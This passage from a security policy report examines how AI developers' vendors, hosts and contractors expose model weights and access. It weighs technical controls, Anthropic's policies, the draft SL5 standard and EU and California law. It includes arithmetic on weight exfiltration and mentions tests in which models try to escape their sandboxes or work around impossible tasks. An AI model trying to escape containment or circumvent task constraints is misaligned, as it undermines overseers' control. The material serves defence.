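A company that uses an unmodified open model can still lose its prompts and keys, but it can choose who runs the model. Moore advises organisations to run models on their own machines where possible, or else to work directly with a major provider and avoid the standard pools that routers offer. Running a model in-house removes the host as a vendor, but the organisation must then secure the machines itself, and a small organisation may do this worse than a good host.

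A breach can do more harm to a company that has tuned its own model. The Fireworks breaches exposed such companies' weights and data, and a company can't cancel a copied dataset the way it can cancel a key.

Developers of restricted models don't publish the weights, so their customers can't follow Moore's first piece of advice. The companies that run these models are mostly the developers and the largest cloud providers, as with Mythos. No published account of the 2026 hosting breaches reports that anyone took a restricted frontier model's weights from one of these companies.

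We can infer little from this about how safe those weights are. The large clouds probably defend themselves better than a young inference provider, but they are also more attractive to the strongest attackers. Moore's method could not have detected a theft of weights, because it places its traps in prompts and an intruder can copy weights without reading any prompts. Three hosts failed to notice that someone was stealing their traffic, so a host's belief that it has not been breached is weak evidence unless the host has looked carefully.

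The hosting breaches do show an indirect way to reach a restricted model. An approved customer may store its key to the model with an ordinary host, as Fireworks' customers stored keys for their evaluation jobs. A thief who takes that key can use the model without breaching the company that runs it. The developer may have no contract with the host and hear of the breach only if its customer reports it. Before approving a customer, a developer could ask where it will store the key and whether the key will work from anywhere else.

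## Technical controls that limit what a compromised vendor can reach

A developer cannot prevent every break-in at its vendors, but it can limit what an intruder gains from one. It can give each account less access, isolate vendors from one another, watch for misuse and cancel access quickly. Egress limits and confidential computing protect the weights, but do little to stop an intruder from using a stolen login.

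### Narrower accounts

To check permissions for each person and model, the server uses a list in which each entry names a worker, a model, what the worker may do with it and when the permission ends. The server identifies the worker behind each request and refuses the request unless it finds a matching entry. A newly added model has no entries, so nobody can use it until someone grants permission. If the vendor runs the login system, it has to attach signed proof of the worker's identity to each request.

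Suppose a vendor has 200 workers and ten models in its environment, and each worker needs two of the models. Checking that each worker is assigned to a model before granting access reduces the number of models a thief with one account can use from ten to two. But someone has to keep 400 entries up to date, and workers sometimes have to wait when their assignments change.

RAND's lowest security level requires only a few predefined roles, such as engineering or IT. Roles this broad are too coarse for controlling vendor access, because a single evaluator role would give every evaluator access to every model. At SL3, nobody has permanent access, and staff must renew their permissions periodically. This suits contract work because forgotten accounts lapse.

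The check does not help if the worker is authorised to use the model, as may have been true in the Mythos case. It can also fail if one administrator can add entries alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation among its security measures, and the same rule could apply to changes in a vendor's permissions.

Unlike an ordinary API key, a short-lived credential expires automatically, often within an hour, and the vendor's software then requests a new one. If the LiteLLM key that still worked after 136 days had been short-lived, it would have expired long before anyone tried it. But expiry alone does not stop a thief who uses a key right away, and Entro's experiment showed that this can happen within minutes.

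Binding the credential to a device closes much of this gap. A security chip in the worker's laptop or the vendor's server holds a private key that never leaves the chip. The chip signs each request, and the developer's server checks the signature and refuses anyone who has copied the credential but doesn't control the device. A cheaper method is to accept requests only from the vendor's network addresses, but an intruder already inside that network would get through.

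Binding credentials to approved machines requires vendors to issue suitable devices and adapt their programs, and work stops if the service that renews credentials fails. Binding also doesn't block an intruder who works through an approved machine. If Uber and Cursor had bound their credentials to Fireworks' servers, the attacker could still have used them from those servers.

### Separate environments

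A vendor with its own environment has separate storage, networks, accounts and keys, and no connection to other vendors' environments. A break-in at one labelling firm then exposes only that firm's projects. The main drawback is upkeep, because a company with 40 vendors has 40 environments to patch and monitor. Vendors may still share a login service or a software package, and a flaw in either could affect all of them.

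Separating a vendor's environment does not protect what is inside it, as Uber found with the one it built for Fireworks. Developers therefore also need to limit what they put in each environment and delete it when the job ends.

At SL4, RAND recommends testing the isolation with software that sits inside the protected area and repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address.

Testers who need deep access are harder to accommodate. The restricted interfaces RAND describes would let them run or fine-tune the model through approved functions, without reading the weights directly. Security staff must review each function carefully, because one that looks harmless may reveal the whole model if someone calls it often enough.

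Another option is a closed room where people can run any code on computers with no network connection, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This gives testers more freedom but is expensive and hard to scale. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for studying a model's internals, do not fit any of the arrangements it proposes.

Either approach would have prevented leaks like those of LLaMA and Mistral's model, because the partners would not have received files to pass on. If a partner must have its own copy, a watermark can at least help trace a leak. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested watermarks hidden in the weights in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust.

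### Logs, scanners and fake keys

A useful log records which person used which model, from which device, when, and how much text came back. If entries name only the vendor, investigators cannot distinguish a thief from 200 honest workers. At SL2, RAND asks for a log that allows new entries but not edits, so that intruders cannot erase evidence of their activity.

Logs help only if someone examines them. RAND recommends adding up each user's activity across sessions, because a large total can go unnoticed when it is split into many small requests. It also recommends looking for changes across all users, which may reveal a thief with many accounts.

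False alarms are the main drawback. If a developer has 2,000 outside workers and each has one odd-looking day in 100, staff will have about 20 alerts a day to investigate, nearly all of them innocent. Comparing activity with each worker's assignment should produce fewer false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute detected its July incident by monitoring data transfers.

Logs that include prompts are worth stealing, as Together AI's stored samples showed. Recording only the user, model, time and amount of text is safer, but then investigators cannot tell what a thief asked. For restricted models, it seems reasonable to keep prompts for a short time in a separate store that few people can open.

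Secret scanners search code for text that matches known password and key formats, and some check whether a key still works. They are cheap, and Truffle Security's estimate for GitHub suggests they help. They miss secrets in unfamiliar formats or in places they cannot read, such as a vendor's private chat. Someone also has to act on their warnings, as the ignored warning about the first xAI key showed.

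Canary tokens, such as fake keys, can reveal thefts that scanners cannot detect. Moore's fake keys exposed break-ins that three hosts had missed. A developer could put a different fake key in each vendor's environment, so that any use of a key would show which environment it was stolen from.

Such traps look less promising against skilled spies. RAND's SL3 measures include honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee should open, but RAND notes that many experts consider them ineffective. The thieves Moore caught were trying stolen keys in bulk, whereas an intelligence agency could be more patient and leave suspicious files alone.

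### Checking software before it runs

Pinning a package means specifying its exact version, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so the installer does not automatically install a new malicious version. If a fingerprint is specified, the installer checks the downloaded file against it and stops if they don't match. Pinning protected LiteLLM's official Docker image in March 2026.

Pinning also delays security fixes until someone updates the list, which can be dangerous. At SL3, RAND wants critical security updates installed on production systems within seven days. One compromise is to wait a day before installing new versions, except for urgent fixes. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were each on PyPI for less than two hours, but it would not stop malicious code that goes unnoticed for more than a day.

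Verification means checking where a package came from and how its maker built it. RAND's SL4 requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for securing the process that turns source code into a finished program. RAND notes that SLSA does not cover the other packages a program depends on and cannot show whether the original code was malicious. In October, LiteLLM's own release system signed the tampered image, so the signature was genuine.

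Allowlisting is stricter still, because computers run only programs that the developer has approved. Anthropic uses a version of it. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a thorough review because they depend on so many other packages. The developer would then have to secure the platforms at great expense or build its own.

Downloaded models need similar checks, since loading a model in some file formats can run code on the computer. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 (about 22%) mentioned in more than 5,000 public code repositories. They found no code that verified a model's origin in the recurring patterns of use they analysed.

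A mention does not prove that anyone was attacked, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that an unsafe model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. Their study shows that many programmers skip the check, but it does not measure how many attacks the check would prevent.

### Cancelling access quickly

To cancel a vendor's access quickly, a developer needs a current list of the vendor's credentials, what each one gives access to, and who can revoke it. In a rehearsal, staff cancel every credential, end any open sessions, and record how long this takes and what stops working. Ending the sessions is essential because some systems let a logged-in user continue after the password or key has changed.

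Rehearsals interrupt work, but they can uncover problems that would be worse in an emergency. Examples include a leaked key that nobody cancelled, at LiteLLM, and tokens that staff could not cancel individually, at Microsoft. Staff who discover such a problem during an incident may hesitate because they do not know what else will break.

Revocation also depends on prompt warnings. Uber disconnected Fireworks on the day it heard of the problem, which was already too late.

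This kind of preparation has broad support, but there is little measurement of its effect. Incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness in Gekker and colleagues' study, where more than 20 experts and leaders contributed to the rankings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining rapid revocation with strong identity checks to deter misuse by insiders and contain it sooner. But revocation cannot recover data or weights that a thief has already copied.

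### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, even if the attack goes undetected. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

Consider a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying them takes

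8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The extra time gives defenders more chances to notice the theft. In Brown and colleagues' model, a thief who needs T days and faces a daily chance p of detection succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thief who needs 22 hours succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one who needs 93 days.

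However, a developer should base the limit on less than the full size of the weights. RAND notes that a less precise copy, or only part of the model, may still be useful to a thief. It recommends assuming the effective size is at least ten times smaller, which would reduce the 93 days to about nine. Brown and colleagues estimate that heavy compression could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days, although they ran their main tests on small open models.

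The same limits barely affect someone who steals access to the interface. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so even the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's distillation complaint would total only about 48 gigabytes at that size.

| What leaves the system | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A tenth of that amount | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
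| 16 million answers of 3 kilobytes | 64 minutes | 4.4 days |
| One answer of 3 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.02 seconds |

A much lower limit would slow distillation, but also all other use. For one type of research access at SL3, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves in a year to less than 1% of the size of the weights. For the model in the example, that is 10 gigabytes a year. At about four bytes of text per token, this allows an average of 80 tokens a second across all users, which might be enough for a small research team but not for a popular chatbot.

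*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing answers before they leave the protected area. Text usually compresses much better than model weights, so this would allow a tighter limit on outgoing data without reducing what users receive. The most capable models could also send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

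A limit on data removal must cover all accounts together. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 working together, or a thief with all their accounts, would need only 20 months. At security level 4 (SL4), RAND wants hardware to enforce the combined limit, for example through cables with limited capacity, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it.

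In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until copying the model weights before being detected would be very difficult. Setting the limits also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. This is the company's own account, and it does not include the limits or any test results.

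Egress limits do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, or protect them once a partner has its own copy. They are also less useful if small models become dangerous. The draft SL5 standard, which requires a physical bandwidth cap, acknowledges that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

### Confidential computing

A company that rents machines to a developer can normally inspect their memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a protected part of the hardware. The process has four main steps:

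1. The chip calculates fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs them with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This signed record is called an attestation.
2. The developer's key server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match approved software.
3. If both checks succeed, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected hardware can read.
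4. The hardware decrypts the weights and runs the model, and the outside system receives only the answers.

If an intruder has changed the software, the fingerprints no longer match and the key server withholds the key. But attestation does not show that the approved software is free of flaws. RAND therefore wants the hardware to run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or the key.

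The host can still see when the model is busy, how much data goes in and out, and how much electricity the machines use. It can also switch the machines off, and it can read prompts if a server outside the protected hardware decrypts them first.

Physical attacks are a serious weakness because the host possesses the machines. In 2024, RAND wrote that confidential computing on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, found that commercial threat models still excluded them, which means chipmakers do not promise to stop someone who can open the machine and tamper with it. RAND's SL4 also requires guards and strict entry controls, but a developer that rents machines depends on the host to provide them.

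Thiergart and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the security of the computer's main processor, so a weakness there could expose the model. They add that current designs cannot prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. The chip might prevent this by checking the order of operations as well as each operation. The draft standard advises developers to test a sample of chips before accepting them, and to check as part of this that the chips keep the host out of protected memory.

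These gaps take time and effort to close. Thiergart and colleagues say hardware security features take years to develop, so developers need to talk to chipmakers while new chips are still in design. Every change to the approved software also requires another review and a new fingerprint.

Security experts nevertheless want confidential computing. RAND reports an "overwhelming consensus" that it is important, and participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked it fourth among their AI security priorities. Neither finding measures how many thefts it prevents. It is probably worthwhile against an intruder who reaches a host's machines over the internet, but it is not yet a reason to trust a host that might tamper with those machines.

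### Which controls block which routes

The table assumes that each control works as intended. "Stops" means the control blocks the usual form of the attack, "limits" means it reduces the loss, and "detects" means it can reveal the attack but not prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from single incidents, since none of the studies above compares similar vendors with and without a control.

A contractor's valid account is the hardest route to close, because the contractor needs some access to do the job. Permission checks and logs help most with this route, and they cost far less than new chips or data centres. Developers should probably start with these controls and short-lived, bound credentials, and reserve the more expensive protections for places that hold model weights.

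| Control | Partner leaks weights | Leaked key | Poisoned package | Contractor's valid account | Breached host | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks for each person and model | No effect on a copy already supplied | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits use of stolen keys | Expert judgement only |
| Short-lived, bound credentials | No effect | Stops most use elsewhere | Limits | No effect | Limits use of stolen keys | Expert judgement; surveys show only that old keys stay valid |
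| Separate environments | Stops, if the partner gets no copy | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Expert judgement only |
| Monitored logs with named users | No effect after copying | Detects | May detect | Detects unusual use | May detect | Some evidence: the AI Security Institute's July incident |
| Secret scanning | No effect | Stops some leaks, detects others | No effect | No effect | No effect | Some evidence: Truffle Security's estimate for GitHub |
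| Canary tokens | No effect | Detects theft from the same place | Detects some theft of keys | Detects some snooping | Detects | Evidence from Moore's tests of hosts; disputed for skilled spies |
| Pinned and verified packages | No effect | No effect | Stops many | No effect | Limits, if a package was the way in | Mixed evidence: worked for LiteLLM's image in March, failed in October |
| Rehearsed revocation | No effect on the copy | Stops further use | Limits use of stolen keys | Stops further use | Limits use of stolen keys | Some evidence that revocation works; expert judgement on rehearsals |
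| Egress limits | No effect on a copy already supplied | No effect on ordinary use | Limits theft of weights | No effect on ordinary use | Limits theft of weights, if the intruder cannot lift the cap | Arithmetic and expert judgement |
| Confidential computing | Limits, if the partner can run but not read the weights | No effect | Limits theft of weights | No effect on ordinary use | Limits theft of weights; weak against physical attack | Expert judgement only |

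## Supplier security in company policies and voluntary standards

Permission checks, short-lived credentials and separate environments limit the damage from a compromised vendor only if the developer applies them to its vendors, which is largely the developer's choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

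Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example because two of the best-known vendor incidents of 2026 involved Anthropic's models, though other developers' commitments may differ. A draft standard for RAND's SL5, which is meant for models that need the strongest protection, contains much more detailed rules for suppliers than Anthropic's policy does, but no company has to follow it.

### What Anthropic has promised

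Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, replaced this approach. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

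Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this division. Its table of safeguards mentions outside software and contractors in the column for recommendations, not the one for company plans. Other Anthropic documents add goals, requests and descriptions, which differ in how binding they are.

| What Anthropic has published | Status | Relevance to suppliers |
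|---|---|---|
| Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Company plan | Protects weights, including those on cloud companies' machines |
| Control outside applications and software updates centrally | Industry recommendation that Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee | Reduces the risk from poisoned packages |
| Reach roughly RAND's SL4 for the most dangerous models | Industry recommendation | Would greatly restrict outsiders' access |
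| Stop even contractors and the chief executive from evading internal usage rules | Industry recommendation for models that can automate AI research | Limits misuse of valid accounts |
| Achieve most of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | Public goal | Includes the physical security of data centres |
| Follow set practices when testing models with reduced cyber safeguards | Request to outside testers | Covers isolation, keys and monitoring |
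| Scan incoming software packages and buy staff computers from vetted manufacturers | Non-binding description from 2024 | Covers what Anthropic installs and buys |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own protection level and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. It combines filters against dangerous requests with security measures to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic's promise to maintain this general level of protection is the firmest commitment in the table, but it does not require any particular check on vendors.

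The recommendation about contractors would apply only after AI reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is late. AI reaches that threshold when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. According to Bloomberg's source, a contractor's access was already enough to expose Mythos in April 2026. Developers need to limit what contractors can do with any restricted model, whether or not it can automate research.

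Anthropic's August 2026 security post gave outside testers more specific instructions. Before a test, they should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task may look for a way around it. Anthropic plans similar practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. The August practices do not apply to customers using models with safeguards, and the post contains no rules for labelling firms.

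The post also describes changes to Anthropic's own systems. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify one another's identity. These changes should make it harder for an intruder to move from a vendor's account into the rest of the company, but they do not make the vendor more secure.

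### Which attackers the policy excludes

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and governments that use broad, untargeted attacks. It excluded governments that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusions to cover all "sophisticated insiders", having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

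It was unclear whether "insider" included cloud companies' staff. Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that it did not. He wrote that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give their own spies physical access to machines running Claude, and that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extended to every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May 2025 exclusion addressed the concern.

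Another member of Anthropic's staff said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access, and cited a US government definition for this. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. He also said that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead of weights, and that he would push for clearer wording.

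Habryka has the better argument about the wording, since few readers would expect "insider" to mean another company's executive. The theft he describes is less convincing as an immediate danger. He put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt it within a year at about 6%, and called that a guess. A developer should still state whether its promises cover a host's staff, because those staff can physically reach the machines.

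Under the same definitions, a labeller who only sends prompts would be a "basic" insider at most, and Anthropic promised strong controls against such insiders. However, the promise concerned the theft of model weights, and a labeller who let friends use a restricted model would not have stolen any weights.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections, so the old exclusions remain a reasonable guide to what those protections can stop. The new industry recommendations contain another exception, under which developers that join a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This could matter for Google, which competes with Anthropic and hosts its models.

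### The SL5 draft standard

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put the protections into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues drew on about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from AI developers and data-centre companies. They thank Clinton, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey, and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse it.

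Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control leaves each organisation to choose the qualification people need to enter a facility without an escort. The draft requires its highest staff clearance, so visiting vendors need a constant escort and someone must log everything they do.

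An overlay saves work for organisations that already use the catalogue, because they can see what SL5 adds to it. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, so it is not a complete list of what SL5 requires.

For suppliers, the draft relies heavily on another NIST publication, SP 800-161, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risk in supply chains. Many of the draft's supplier rules consist of an instruction to apply that guide, followed by a sentence on what to emphasise. Together they describe a process that starts before a purchase and continues throughout the contract:

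1. The developer lists its direct suppliers, what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are.
2. It writes security requirements into the contract and requires suppliers to impose them on their own subcontractors.
3. It tests and inspects products before using them, which includes checking for counterfeit parts.
4. It assesses every supplier continuously against the same baseline.

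The second step uses a flow-down clause. A developer that keeps its plans in Notion has no contract with Notion's supplier Fireworks or with Fireworks' cloud company. The clause would require Notion to put the same security duties in its contract with Fireworks, and Fireworks to put them in its contract with the cloud company. Under the draft, developers should also investigate such indirect suppliers themselves, down to the fifth party, here the cloud company.

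Flow-down clauses are worth having because they cost little and cover companies the developer may not know about. But the developer can usually enforce the duties only against its direct supplier, and a small firm may have little power to change a large cloud company's standard terms. Warnings also have to pass back up the chain. If each company has three days to warn its customer, the developer in this example could wait nine days, while thieves can test a stolen key within minutes. A better clause would let whichever company in the chain first finds a breach warn everyone affected.

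### Staff levels and weight enclaves

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access and level 5 the few people who look after model weights. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. People at levels 4 and 5 also have interviews, and the developer interviews their references.

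The obligations grow with each level. Level 3 adds restrictions on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, level 4 adds notice of travel, and level 5 adds restrictions after the person leaves. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. The levels also apply to external developers, meaning people at other companies who build hardware or critical components, so a supplier's engineer would go through the same process as an employee with similar access.

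The weights stay in enclaves, isolated networks for the systems that use them directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Larger transfers between enclaves must use encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

The wider SL5 network around the enclaves has no connection to outside networks either. A labelling firm could not log in from its own office, and a tester would have to work inside an approved facility. This would block most of the routes intruders used in 2026, but it would also rule out sharing a model with dozens of companies over the internet, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and gains more from using a model internally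 than from selling access, so the draft is less helpful for a restricted model that outside customers use every day.

Vendors' work could still enter the network as data. The draft treats outside data much like hardware, because both can carry hidden attacks. Training examples from a contractor would stay in a separate area while software screened them, and people would review at least some of what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

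### Cost, vetting and certificates

Security on this scale is expensive and slows research. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It gave less attention to physical security. Anthropic plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but has not published the productivity loss it measured.

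Supporters of SL5 can reply that waiting would be worse, since nobody can redesign a chip or rebuild a data centre in a few months. To limit delays, the draft would also let researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves. Still, a small vendor could not afford most of these measures. Gekker and colleagues favour public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Irregular, which employs three of the study's authors, disclosed that it could profit from some of the recommendations, although independent reviewers checked them for bias.

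However much a private company spends on vetting, it cannot search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough against the strongest states. They suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also list as unresolved how to monitor staff in California and Illinois, where the law restricts it, and how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard.

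The method also scales badly to contract work. Rescreening Mercor's 100,000 experts every 18 months, even at the lowest level, would mean about 5,600 checks a month, many on people who work only a few hours. Developers should reserve deep vetting for the few outsiders who need sensitive access and give everyone else accounts that can do little damage.

Many companies ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report instead of inspecting the vendor themselves. The report is an independent accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, although people often call it a certificate. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

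A vendor with 500 customers cannot host 500 separate inspections, so a SOC 2 report gives them all the results of one audit. Preparing for the audit also makes the vendor write down who has access and remove access for people who have left. A Type 2 report with few failures is some evidence of good security habits.

The audit report contains much less information about what an intruder could reach through the vendor. The vendor's management decides which systems the report covers and may leave out the controls of its own suppliers. The audit also examines the vendor's controls, whereas the permissions attached to a vendor's key are usually set in the customer's systems. An accountant examining Fireworks, for example, would have had little reason to test which driver records the company's credentials could open in the environment Uber had built.

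A developer can use a SOC 2 report to reject careless vendors if it reads the scope, the list of excluded suppliers and the failures the accountant found. The developer still needs its own list of the vendor's credentials.

### More suppliers or fewer

The draft recommends that developers use several suppliers for critical components where possible, so that a single failure does not stop their work or compromise everything at once. The Irregular case shows why this is attractive, since one firm's mistake affected four developers. But each additional tester needs its own access to the models, which gives intruders another firm to attack.

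Whether a second supplier helps depends on how the developer uses it. For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. If each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, an intruder who needs to defeat both has a chance of

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

or 0.04%. Now suppose that two labelling firms each hold the same confidential instructions. A break-in at either firm is enough, so the chance of a leak is

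1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%, twice the risk with one firm. The 2% is again only an illustration.

If the developer splits the instructions so that each firm holds half, the chance of losing something is still about 4%, but a single break-in exposes only half of them. Splitting is therefore better than duplicating, though the expected loss is no lower than with one firm.

A developer that mainly fears an interruption could keep a second firm under contract but give it no accounts until they are needed. The second firm would then take longer to start work, but it would not give attackers another way in before that. For protective equipment, using products from two suppliers in series, so that an attacker must get past both, seems clearly worthwhile if the developer can afford the upkeep.

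### What developers have adopted for their vendors

Anthropic's August request to outside testers is the best evidence that a developer has imposed new security measures on its vendors, although the company did not publish how many testers agreed or any inspection results. OpenAI's promise to review what it expects of testers is a weaker step.

Other evidence suggests that a developer's safeguards can miss its vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, which left roughly 400,000 chats a day unfiltered.

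Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users, so the gap was not necessarily a breach of its commitments. But anyone who stole a contractor's account during those 11 months could have used a model without the filters applied to ordinary customers.

Detection was also weak. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents in Irregular's tests. This is a critic's interpretation, but it is consistent with Anthropic's admission that its security drive had missed outside evaluations.

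No developer appears to have claimed that it meets the SL5 draft, and gaps in current AI chips would make full compliance difficult even for a willing company. The involvement of Anthropic and OpenAI staff shows interest in the standard but does not mean that either company has adopted it.

An outsider would also struggle to verify a developer's claims about its vendors. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems as the seventh most important priority, which suggests that existing audits are not yet adequate. A useful audit would sample a developer's vendors, test their credentials and compare the access each credential gives with the access the vendor's work requires.

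## Legal duties and contract terms for supplier security

An auditor can inspect a vendor only if a law or contract gives it the right. The AI laws of the EU and California place their duties on developers, who then have to bind their vendors by contract. A US defence law also covers companies that store or host AI for the military, but it does not affect them until the Department of Defense writes the rules.

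### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers the security of the most capable models in one clause. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

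Because the clause protects the model as a whole, it can reasonably be read to cover stolen logins as well as stolen weights. It does not mention suppliers, and the word "adequate" leaves much room for interpretation. The Commission could not enforce the clause until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine for poor security is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

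Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted its security chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it. Several of its measures concern outsiders. A developer that signs the Code agrees to:

- check the background of contractors who can reach unreleased weights, or the systems that control access to them;
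- use outside evaluators that have "appropriate" information security;
- keep a register of every device and place where weights are stored;
- approve each person and program with access to the weights, and review the list at least every six months;
- restrict account sharing and require a second login check;
- give outsiders a secure way to report security problems.

The last measure would have helped GitGuardian, which spent hours looking for a security contact at xAI. The six-month review is too slow for contractors who work on a project for a few weeks. A labeller who only sends prompts to an unreleased model would probably not need a background check, because the checks are for people who might read or change the weights. Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if they justify the change to the Commission's AI Office.

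Signatories to the Code must plan for outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to RAND's OC3. They must also plan for insiders, including senior managers and senior researchers. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer, according to the copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This requirement does not mention stolen interface access, and the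 law puts no security duty on vendors.

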